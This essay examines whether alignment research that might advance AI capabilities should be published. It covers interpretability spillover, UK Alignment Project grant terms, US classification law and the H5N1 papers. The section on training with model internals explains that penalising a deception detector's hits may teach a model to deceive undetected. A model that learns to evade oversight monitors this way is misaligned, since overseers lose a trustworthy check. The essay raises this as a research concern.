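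In *LawrenceC's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has had concrete effects on capability. But he gave interpretability little credit for Mamba itself, because researchers had long studied how models perform toy tasks, and Gu and Dao did not use the measurements that Olsson and colleagues had developed. Chan was not very sure of this judgment, but the H3 results also suggest it. The finding gave designers a good reason to take recall seriously, though they might have done so anyway, since the recall task was already six years old.

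Interpretability research would get more credit for advancing capabilities if it were defined more broadly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* includes informal analysis of how attention behaves, such as the study of tokens that attract far more attention than their meaning warrants, and argues that this work has led to many fundamental improvements. But much of this work is ordinary model development, which an alignment program would not need to fund.

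### The argument over publishing

H3 alarmed some alignment researchers, which was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* in 2023. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer the computations inside a model. Hobbhahn and Chan thought it could advance capabilities by producing a useful insight directly, inspiring one, or helping developers test changes faster. They knew of two capability papers that induction heads had inspired, but of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable.

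One argument for publishing interpretability research is that alignment probably needs many people who can build on each other's work, and newcomers cannot see documents that circulate privately. Publication also brings criticism and gives researchers an incentive to check their findings. The argument against is that nobody can take back a published idea, and most machine learning researchers who read it will care more about capability than about alignment. A few results probably account for most of the effect on capabilities, so a researcher who has published five minor papers without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

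Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that whether to publish interpretability research depends on the result. They would publish low-risk work widely, such as the discovery of another circuit in a known model, but would first share work with high potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people and organizations. They expected the most danger from basic insights into how networks work, because these could change how developers design or train models.

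People on both sides agreed that capability researchers greatly outnumber interpretability researchers, but they disagreed about which field benefits more from published interpretability results. One commenter argued that publishing helps interpretability more, because each result adds more to a small field than to a large one. In the discussion of the H3 case study, another argued that it helps capabilities more, because more people would use any given result for that purpose and capability is the easier problem. I think the first argument works for results that are mainly useful to interpretability researchers, such as a better tool for finding circuits, while the second is stronger for general insights that either group could use.

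Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted a large, thriving field and thought secrecy would harm it more than some spillover would. He thought choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish, since most work that would be harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. Nate Soares would have preferred a large community that shares its results internally, keeps them from outsiders and promises not to use them to advance capabilities. James Payor, a commenter, admired Anthropic's work on Transformer circuits but expected that publishing it had been harmful, and gave Hyena as an example of what it inspires.

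Payor's alternative was to share results within a research group or at invitation-only workshops. He admitted he had no good answer for independent researchers or small organizations. Another commenter replied with the writer 1a3orn's argument that interpretability improves through the work of thousands of users, much as open-source software does. On this view, enabling everyone to look inside their models would be worth having capabilities arrive six months sooner. Secrecy would do much less harm if progress depended on one big insight that a small group could find alone.

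A contributor named Lucius argued that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still bad at explaining models, and that it had done little for alignment for the same reason. He expected both benefits to grow together. If he is right, the small effect of H3 is weak evidence about the risk of publishing better interpretability research later.

### Using interpretability to train models

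In 2026 the dispute shifted to a more direct use of interpretability. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the company Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation and announced a plan to use interpretability to control what models learn. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* compares ordinary training to an expensive lottery ticket, because developers choose the data and the objective but see the effects only afterward.

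In February 2026, Goodfire published *Features as Rewards*, a paper on reducing hallucinations with rewards based on the model's internal features. Whether this counts as capability spillover depends on what one thinks alignment should achieve.

Critics worry instead that such training could make the tools unreliable. Suppose a detector looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and training penalizes the model whenever the detector finds one. The model may become honest, or it may learn to deceive in ways that the detector misses. The detector would find no deception in either case, so the developer could no longer use it as an independent check. Some researchers therefore call such training "the most forbidden technique". A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* wanted to keep interpretability tools as a "held-out test set for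 alignment", meaning a test that isn't used in training.

Nanda wrote that post in February 2026 to defend the research. He said that he and other safety researchers had worked on the same topic, and that it would be a mistake not to find out whether the technique helps. He did not know whether using it on the most advanced models would be good overall. He also saw no imminent risk or benefit, because the technique would be very hard to fit into how companies currently train those models.

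Goodfire's method may avoid the problem with the detector. The company splits the changes that training would make to a model into meaningful parts and chooses which to apply. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, which describes the method, says it is unclear whether this difference is enough. A commenter on the post thought some ways of using interpretability in training would make matters worse and others could be good, but that nobody yet had a theory to tell them apart.

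Publishing a tool may be risky even if the tool does not advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that if researchers publish powerful tests for deception, companies might train their models to pass them. A public program could reduce this risk by publishing how its detector works and keeping the trained detector for its own tests, though a company could still build a similar one.

### How this case compares with RLHF

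The evidence that interpretability research has advanced capabilities is weaker than the evidence for RLHF. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and its labelers' preferences show how much the method improved earlier models. Research on induction heads influenced which tests some architecture designers used, but the designers then built something different. Their papers acknowledge the influence, but the measured benefit was modest and came from small models. Mamba's later success depended mostly on other ideas.

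The influence did arrive much sooner. H3 appeared nine months after the Anthropic paper, while ChatGPT came five years after the 2017 paper on RLHF. A reviewer would also have had less to measure, because the Anthropic paper included no improved model to test for capabilities. The most visible warning was its claim that one simple mechanism might explain most of a valuable ability. To see how that claim could be used, the reviewer would have needed to know that less compute-intensive alternatives to attention were bad at recall.

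A government could not have prevented this spillover by restricting its own alignment program, because the finding came from Anthropic. But US government agencies helped fund the work that used it. The H3 and Hyena teams both thank the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research for their support.

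## What grantees of the UK's Alignment Project may publish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) left most questions about publication in the Alignment Project to be settled project by project, although a government that pays for alignment research can set conditions before the work starts. By contrast, RLHF and the work on induction heads came out of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which could decide for themselves what to publish.

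### Who pays, and for what

AISI opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists two British public research funders and several philanthropic ones among the first partners. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government joined later. The UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total by February 2026, when AISI awarded the first 60 grants.

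AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101 applications. Each shortlisted team worked with a research sponsor, an expert who helped improve the proposal but had no vote on it.

The second round that the government promised for summer 2026 now looks unlikely, though AISI still expects to run other academic grant programs. For now, the publication terms matter mainly for the first 60 projects. AISI recommended that the projects it funds directly last four to six months, so some of those have probably finished.

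At least one of the 60 projects could produce capability spillover. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions today's optimizers will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli's method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training toward aligned solutions. But the project will also test whether a change to the model's attention blocks improves performance and makes training converge faster, which could make strong models cheaper to train. AISI describes both aims in the same paragraph and does not treat the second as a risk.

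### What AISI told applicants

Applicants asked about publication twice at a webinar in August 2025. One wanted to know whether the funders would have to approve results before anyone published or sold them. Another asked about restrictions because there seemed to be "multiple funders in the background". The answers are in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025):

- AISI or its partners will decide on any restrictions case by case, depending on the source of the money and the type of project.
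- Standard reporting rules will generally apply to grants.
- Projects with venture capital may face "additional considerations around commercial or sensitive information".

The last point affects companies, because for-profit applicants may receive an investment in exchange for shares, while universities and nonprofits typically receive grants.

These answers give grantees little guidance. AISI provides no criteria for deciding whether a result is too dangerous to publish, and it mentions neither capability spillover nor misuse. It doesn't specify who makes the decision. It refers applicants to "the funder" in one answer and to their research sponsor in the other, and the two may not work for the same organization. AISI also sets no deadline for a reply and offers no appeal.

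Venture capital investors in a safety startup will want to protect whatever gives the company an advantage, and a method that also makes models more capable is worth more than one that only makes them safer. The results with the most capability spillover may therefore be the most likely to stay private. That would slow competitors down, but commercial secrecy is a poor substitute for a decision about public risk, because the startup could still sell the method to any AI company that paid for it.

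### What the grant agreement adds

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds AISI, has published an example of the agreement its grantees sign, though other partners may use different terms. The example contains no review before publication, no duty to publish and no test for harm. If anything, it favors openness, since researchers may charge the cost of publishing and publicizing their results to the grant.

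Grantees can most likely publish their research, because the agreement gives them ownership of the material they produce. A separate clause could cause confusion because it bars them from disclosing confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning the department. The definition of confidential information includes anything the parties develop during the project, so the clause, read alone, would seem to cover the research itself. It is less clear whether grantees may publish an idea that came from an AISI research sponsor on one of the monthly calls, because the department might regard that idea as its own.

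The confidentiality definition closely matches the one in the UK government's *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* (2025), a template with blanks for the department's name and the grant's purpose, so it probably wasn't written with alignment in mind.

A grantee who worries about spillover cannot keep a result secret either, because the department receives a license to use the material for other projects, which includes a right to publish it. If the Stanford team had a DSIT grant, found a way to train models at half the cost, and withheld the details, the department could publish them anyway.

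To stop a paper, the department would have to rely on indirect pressure. It pays monthly in arrears, reviews the work every month and can end a grant for any reason with 30 working days' notice. This pressure might persuade a team in the middle of a project, but it has much less force after the last payment, when many teams publish. Disputes go first to the two people who manage the grant and then, after 15 working days, to a meeting between more senior contacts on each side, with no independent party involved.

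### Duties that usually come with public money

Most public research funders have firmer rules, and nearly all of them push toward openness.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder and a partner in the Alignment Project, requires grantees to make their peer-reviewed articles free to read as soon as they are published. The articles normally carry a license that lets anyone reuse the text with credit. A 2022 White House memorandum told US agencies to end the 12-month delay that journals could impose before a federally funded paper became free. Agencies had until the end of 2025 to comply, and the National Institutes of Health applied its new rule from July 2025.

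The European Union's research program, Horizon Europe, also requires immediate free access to papers. Its principle for research data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Grantees can keep data closed for reasons such as privacy, security or commercial interest, but are expected to justify doing so.

Open access rules for papers determine who can read an article once a journal has accepted it, but they don't oblige anyone to write one. If the Stanford team published its theory and left out the change that made training faster, the paper could still fully comply with UKRI's access rule. The European principle is more relevant because it allows exceptions, and a security exception might conceivably cover a training method. But the principle doesn't specify how much faster AI progress would have to be before closure became "necessary".

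AISI's earlier grants for protecting society and infrastructure from AI risks, which ran through UKRI, imposed a much stronger duty. Under AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), recipients had to make "every reasonable effort" to share their knowledge with the public, and to release any software under an open-source license, unless UKRI agreed otherwise in writing. A grantee with a worrying result would at least have known that the default was to share it and that an exception needed UKRI's written agreement.

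The DSIT agreement has no such default. AISI may have wanted more freedom for alignment research, but the change could equally be a side effect of using a different department's paperwork.

### How ARIA approached the same problem

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder that also supports the Alignment Project, thought much harder about release in its own AI safety program. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), which contains ARIA's call for proposals, offered £18 million to a single organization to adapt the most advanced AI techniques to produce systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA expected the work to be done in a secure environment, with serious measures against leaks of model weights and "concrete algorithmic ideas".

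The organization would also need a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing its technology served humanity. Applicants had to explain how they would decide when to release inventions openly. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts because it didn't expect them to meet its governance and security standards, but either could set up a separate nonprofit.

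Unlike AISI, ARIA required a decision-maker to be named before the research began. ARIA's test was still vague, because people who disagree about spillover could each claim to be serving humanity. ARIA's model would also be hard to apply to the Alignment Project, whose grantees include researchers at Stanford, Yale and MIT. Few of them would move to a secure site for a grant of a few hundred thousand pounds, and academic careers depend on publication.

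ARIA later revised the program. By 2026 it was funding teams for cyber defense under the same technical area, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The 2025 call shows what a funder can demand, but not how such a board would handle a difficult result.

ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), which sets out the agency's ordinary grant terms, requires only that grantees give notice before anyone publishes their results, 30 days ahead where practicable and never less than 48 hours. This allows time to discuss a possible patent, because publication can destroy the right to one, but ARIA cannot veto publication. An alignment fund could use the same month to ask whether a method makes models more capable, and most grantees would barely notice the change.

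| Terms | Default | Notice before publication | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's systemic safety grants | Share results and open the software | None stated | Grantee, with exceptions agreed by UKRI |
| DSIT's Alignment Project agreement | None | None | Grantee, though DSIT may also publish |
| ARIA's standard grants | Exploit results commercially where possible | Normally 30 days | Grantee, after talking to ARIA |
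| ARIA's £18 million call | For applicants to propose | For applicants to propose | The organization's board |

### Does paying for research create a right to see it?

People often defend open access by saying that the public has already paid for the research. As an argument for publishing every result of an alignment program, it needs several steps:

1. Taxpayers paid for the research.
2. People who pay for something have a right to what it produces.
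3. Research produces knowledge, and a right to knowledge is a right to read it.
4. The program must therefore publish all its results.

The first premise is only partly true of the Alignment Project, because its funders include OpenAI, Anthropic and private investors as well as taxpayers in Britain, Canada and Australia. The argument applies fully to a project that DSIT alone pays for, but only weakly to a startup that raised its money from a venture fund. This is a reason to treat the two differently, as AISI intends to, but the public still has a claim to the startup's result if AISI's staff or publicly funded computing power contributed to it.

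The second premise is too strong as it stands. Taxpayers pay for next summer's school exams and for the tax office's plans to catch fraud, and publishing either in advance would ruin what they paid for. Officials hold this information on the public's behalf, and the public can demand that they use it well.

The third premise is attractive because a scientific result, unlike an exam paper, doesn't usually lose its value when more people know it. If a researcher in Brazil reads a British paper on detecting deception in language models, British taxpayers lose nothing, and they may gain if she finds a mistake in it. Capability spillover weakens this reasoning. If the paper helps a careless developer build a dangerous system sooner, that system could harm the taxpayers who funded the research, among others.

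The familiar complaint that the public pays twice, once for the research and again for the journal subscription, is a good objection to paywalls. It doesn't apply to an unpublished training method, because no one is charging the public to read it.

A right to have research used well is easier to defend than a right to see all of it. It still supports publication in most cases, since other people can check published work and build on it, but it allows an exception when release would probably hurt the public more than help. The exception would be hard to justify if the Stanford method made training 5% cheaper, because AI companies regularly find savings of that size themselves. But if the method made training ten times cheaper, taxpayers could reasonably want someone to consider the consequences before it was published.

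An obvious objection is that the public can't tell whether officials have good reasons for keeping a result secret. Suppose a project financed partly by OpenAI found that a common safety technique fails on OpenAI's models. A funder could cite spillover as the reason for withholding the paper when the real reason was embarrassment. So even the weaker right requires some openness. Taxpayers would need to know that a result exists, what it cost and the grounds for withholding it, and someone with no stake in the decision would need to have read it in full. The fund's advisory board would need conflict-of-interest rules to take on that job, because one member, Yoshua Bengio, founded a nonprofit that received a grant, and another works at Google DeepMind.

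AISI's case-by-case rule doesn't satisfy either version of the right. A grantee can withhold a publicly funded result without telling anyone, or publish one with large capability spillover without anyone having considered whether publishing it was wise.

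## Classification law, from atomic secrets to AI

A government may be able to stop a paper by classifying the result, even if the grant agreement gives it no say over publication. Under US law, a piece of information on most subjects is classified only if an official decides to classify it, but information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

### The two routes

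The general rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets four conditions for classifying information:

1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The US government owns, produced or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, cryptology, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
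4. The official reasonably expects that disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified. The order forbids classification to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and exempts basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". If the official can't set an earlier date, secrecy normally lasts 10 years, but can be extended to 25. If a government laboratory had written the 2017 paper on RLHF and an official had classified it for 10 years, it would still be secret now, four years after ChatGPT came out.

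The second route is the Atomic Energy Act. It covers "Restricted Data", which the Department of Energy (DOE) defines in *Restricted Data* as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Congress passed the first version in 1946. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, it kept the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and put them under a new civilian commission. The act also cut off nuclear sharing with Britain.

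Lawyers call such information "born secret". As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the current act, from 1954, applies equally to a government laboratory, a company and an undergraduate who works out the information alone. People who share Restricted Data can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. The government can also ask a court to stop them beforehand.

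The act reverses the burden of proof in Order 13526. Under the act's section on *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, nuclear information becomes public only after the government finds that publication poses no "undue risk".

In practice, "born secret" is not fully automatic. If someone in the United States produces nuclear information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that it is Restricted Data, and must do so in writing, according to the government's online code of regulations (eCFR). The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, *§ 1045.90*. The notice can leave out the details, but it could still create an attention hazard by drawing interest to the information.

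Both routes were still in force in the second half of 2026. In August the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the current rules come from Order 13526. DOE's regulations on *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) are based on both the order and the act.

### The protection for fundamental research

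In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining too much from open American science. President Reagan responded in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and leaves those results unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the agency must classify it, and should consider whether to do so before making the award. The agency may not restrict what researchers report about unclassified work unless a statute allows it.

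Under this policy, an agency worried about capability spillover can't simply tell a university team to publish its paper without the training code. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. But a later president could replace it without Congress, because it is a presidential policy. Universities have also complained that some agencies put approval clauses into research contracts despite the policy.

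Export controls contain a matching exclusion. The controls can require a license to send technology abroad, and they treat showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. Without the exclusion, a professor might need a license to discuss a controlled method with a student from China. The Commerce Department's rules therefore don't cover technology or software that comes out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

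That exclusion applies only if the researchers are free to publish and haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The rules allow a short review to protect a patent, but they have no similar exception for a university's funder to check a paper for dangerous capabilities. A public alignment program that reserved a veto over publication could therefore bring the unpublished work it funds under export controls, though most of it might still need no license. Requiring 30 days' notice, as ARIA's standard grants do, would probably be safer because the researchers could still publish whatever they liked.

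### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

The best-known court case on the born-secret rule began in 1979, when the writer Howard Morland prepared an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Zhang and Henderson recount that he based the article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How we got it – why we're telling it", on public material and interviews with scientists and DOE employees.

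The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the scientific information was in the public domain, but argued that Morland had combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. Similarly, Order 13526 now lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something that the separate facts do not.

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case continued. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. People fear the same kind of harm from capability spillover, that published alignment research could help others develop more capable AI faster.

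The government dropped the case that September, before the appeals court had ruled, because there was no longer a secret to protect. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, had described much of the same information as Morland's article in a letter to a senator, and a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, had printed the letter. *The Progressive* published the article in November. By then it had also come out that a public library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had held reports with similar information, which officials had declassified by mistake.

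No appeals court therefore decided whether the government may silence a private citizen who works out a nuclear secret from public sources. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that Warren's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but they think it could matter for AI companies. Once Warren found the article potentially harmful, he seems to have assumed that the magazine had "reason to believe" it would injure the country. An AI company that has publicly warned that its models might help people build nuclear weapons could have trouble denying that it knew of the danger. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would find liability if a model gave instructions for a bomb, even if it assembled them from public sources. This seems too confident, because the main precedent is a preliminary ruling in a case that the government abandoned.

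Keeping a training method secret this way would probably be even harder. Hansen could assemble a description of the bomb but had no way to build one, while many researchers could test a simple training idea on their own models within weeks.

### One alignment result in three places

Suppose the imaginary team with the method for truthful progress reports works in the United States. The method has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so the Atomic Energy Act doesn't apply. Executive Order 13526 might apply, depending on the team's workplace and who paid for the research.

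A university team working on a federal grant can publish its method unless the agency classifies it, which wouldn't be easy. It isn't clear that the government owns or controls a grantee's discovery, or that the team produced it "for" the government, so a lot may depend on the grant agreement. An official would also have to describe the expected damage, for instance that a rival state could build AI agents for longer jobs a year sooner. If the method counts as basic research, the agency can classify it only if it is also clearly related to national security.

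Under Order 13526, grantees who believe they have produced something that requires classification must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The UK's Alignment Project has no procedure this definite. But the agency would base its decision on potential damage to national security, and a method that modestly sped up AI progress everywhere might not qualify. If the agency did classify the method, any team members without clearances would lose the right to work on it.

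Whether the US government can classify research also depends on who funds it. It would have little basis for classifying the same professors' work if they had only a British grant, as may be the case for some of the Alignment Project's researchers at US universities.

When scientists in a government laboratory produce the method, the second condition is met from the start. They usually need their employer's approval to publish anyway, and under the export rules, research by federal scientists can keep the exclusion despite an agency's review. An official who wanted to classify the method would have to record a reason and a date or event for its release.

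Cleared staff who think the decision is wrong can challenge it before an impartial official or panel, then appeal to an interagency panel. But according to ISOO, the interagency panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. An AI training method could easily be obsolete before the panel reached the appeal about it.

Partial release is also possible. If only a small part of a document is secret, the order directs officials to put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable. The laboratory could publish its honesty results and keep the training settings in the addendum.

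If a company develops a method with its own money, the government neither owns nor controls the method, so it can't classify it. The company may publish the method, keep it as a trade secret or sell it. If the company applies for a patent, the patent office can impose a secrecy order, and if it wants to send the unpublished method abroad, it may need an export license. According to the America First Policy Institute, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's AI models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, after a demonstration that users could get around their safeguards. Export controls are aimed at foreign access, however, and generally don't cover a method that the company has openly published.

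The government can also ask companies to pause research without classifying it. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked leading AI companies to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. He compares the National Security Agency's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". A private request can be faster than classification, and it can cover research that the order doesn't. But it doesn't require a named official, a written reason or an end date, and the company has no formal decision to appeal.

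The government therefore has the least legal power over the companies, which build the most capable models, and the most over its own scientists. A program that moved sensitive alignment research from companies into government laboratories would make that research easier to keep secret, whether or not anyone intended this.

### AI as an atomic secret

In mid-2026, some press reports suggested that US officials were considering treating AI like atomic secrets. The reports were probably based on a June 30 speech by CIA director John Ratcliffe at an Amazon Web Services event. In the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he described conversations with the president's security and economic advisers about the most advanced models. He said it would not be misplaced to call their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

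Most of the speech is about buying technology faster and working more closely with companies, which was also the focus of The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach*. The speech does not propose classifying AI research, and there seems to be no public plan to make such research born secret.

The ATOMIC Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, makes a narrower connection between AI and nuclear secrets. It would have DOE laboratories test large developers' models for nuclear risks. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill counts it as an "AI nuclear incident" when a model generates Restricted Data. This approach treats the nuclear information a model might produce as secret and leaves AI research itself open.

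Even under current law, some alignment research might fall under nuclear secrecy rules. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of an open model could be born secret if users can retrieve nuclear weapons information from them. For a closed model, whose answers the company can filter, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. A team that tests whether a model refuses nuclear questions might therefore have to keep some of its transcripts secret, even though its testing method is harmless.

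To make AI research itself born secret, Congress would have to define which research the law covered. The nuclear definition is broad but tied to weapons and particular materials. A similar law for AI might cover "methods that substantially increase a model's capabilities", which could include RLHF, a new attention layer, and the imaginary team's way of making models honest. A student might commit a crime by posting a training trick before anyone had checked whether it was dangerous. Some security scholars also criticize nuclear comparisons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that they are steering AI policy off course.

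### A closed national project

The government could bring much more AI research under existing classification law by taking over the research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something like this in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build AI much smarter than people, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure location. They would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

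Aschenbrenner's main argument for closing the project is that China could otherwise steal both the model weights and the algorithmic breakthroughs. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) draws a similar comparison with Los Alamos, the hidden town that the Manhattan Project built in 1943. Aschenbrenner adds that competing companies might neglect safety, while a single project could use some of its lead over rivals to solve alignment problems. He presents this mainly as a forecast and admits he isn't confident that the government would be competent.

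He doesn't think the government would need to nationalize the companies. It might work with them as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Even this looser arrangement would make a large difference to publication, because an official could classify researchers' results while they still worked for the same company. A company's privately funded training method is outside Order 13526, but the same method developed under a defense contract is information produced for the government.

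Agencies can also classify results without an official considering each one separately. They write classification guides, which list the kinds of information that are secret, and staff who restate such information have to mark their own documents accordingly. If a guide listed methods for training models on long tasks, the imaginary team would have to mark its honesty paper secret, and nobody would necessarily ask whether publishing it would do more good than harm.

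Sharing the method with outsiders would then be difficult. Under Order 13526, people get access to classified information only if they need it for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A company that wanted to make its commercial chatbot more honest would probably not qualify, and an independent academic who wanted to check the result might not either. The project could declassify particular findings, but someone would have to prepare each release and defend it to colleagues whose job is to prevent leaks.

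*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, but proposes ways to make a centralized project safer. Separate teams would pursue different approaches to alignment and meet regularly to compare results. They would report dangerous capabilities to the project's leadership, internal auditors and a risk monitoring team. Staff could also dissent through a formal channel, with a representative to keep them anonymous. These measures could replace some of the criticism that alignment researchers now get from publishing, but the critics would mostly belong to the same project and depend on it for their jobs.

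The proposal also asks the project's leadership to be willing to stop racing and turn to diplomacy if the evidence suggested that nobody could build such AI safely. A rival government would have little reason to trust an American warning about this, since the United States would also benefit if the rival slowed down. To convince the rival, the project might have to share detailed alignment results, including failed experiments on its most capable models, and those results could also show the rival how the models work.

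## The H5N1 transmissibility papers

In December 2011 the US government asked two scientific journals to leave experimental details out of papers on bird flu research it had helped to fund. It had not classified the research and could not order the journals to comply. It planned to give the details privately to scientists and health officials who needed them. It dropped the plan within four months, and both journals later published the papers.

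### What the two teams found

H5N1 influenza, often called bird flu, spreads easily among birds. It rarely infects people, but it is often fatal when it does. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the 2013 Congressional Research Service report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all the patients had been in close contact with infected poultry. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to pass easily from person to person.

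The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid several groups to investigate the transmissibility of H5N1. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers use ferrets because their respiratory systems resemble ours.

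The results raised worries that the virus might escape from a laboratory or that someone might deliberately make it using the published papers. Withholding details could not reduce the risk from the virus that the two teams already had, but it might keep others from making more.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any security review. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. NIH had paid their teams to find out what would make the virus more transmissible, but the Congressional Research Service found that NIH did not realize the results could be misused until the teams submitted their manuscripts.

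### The request to withhold details

The editors of *Science* referred Fouchier's paper to NIH, which sent it to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advised the government on biological research that could be misused. In 2005 NSABB had reviewed two papers on the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic and agreed that the journals should publish them.

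This time the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, agreed. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called the recommendations non-binding and promised secure access to the omitted details for people with a legitimate need. Board member Michael Osterholm said he knew of no earlier recommendation like it in the life sciences, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

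The board wanted to release the finding that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals (the "idea", in Bostrom's terms) and withhold the instructions for making it so (the "data"). Health officials needed to know about the finding, and Fouchier had already reported it at a conference.

Both teams reluctantly agreed. Many leading flu researchers also paused their own experiments of this kind, and the voluntary pause lasted until January 2013.

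### Why selective sharing failed

No system existed for sharing the details with only some people. To create one, HHS would have had to decide who qualified, who would store the papers, how to punish a recipient who passed them on, and how to handle later research that built on the withheld details. HHS looked into this and concluded that restricted sharing was infeasible for these two papers.

Export law made the problem worse because the teams lost the fundamental research exclusion from US export controls when they agreed to hold back details. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that when NSABB met again in March 2012, the organizers needed special licenses from the US and Dutch governments before foreign experts at the meeting could read the revised papers. The experts received paper copies and had to hand them back.

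Freedom of information law was another likely obstacle. Anyone can request records from a US federal agency, and the papers were unclassified. An agency that stored them might have found an exemption, but it would have struggled to promise that no request or lawsuit would succeed.

If the United States had restricted the results, some countries where bird flu circulates might also have become less willing to send virus samples to foreign laboratories. They supply these samples under an international agreement that links access to them with a share in the benefits of the research. An expert group that WHO convened in February 2012 favored publishing both papers in full, partly for this reason.

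By the March meeting, the board's only remaining choices were to recommend full publication or none. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had said "legal and security impediments" ruled out sharing with some people and not others.

### How the board changed its mind

On March 30, 2012, the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision.

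NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the test it used. The board supports unrestricted communication with two exceptions:

- Someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety.
- The risks of misuse are so great that no amount of potential benefit could justify them.

The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They said they would have to reconsider if a paper described such a virus. They also expected the results to be of some benefit to health officials who track the virus, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation.

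The six dissenters read the same revised paper by Fouchier and concluded that it would enable misuse "immediately and directly". They also doubted the benefits. They thought existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus in time, and that too much attention to changes seen in a laboratory might distract officials from more important changes in nature.

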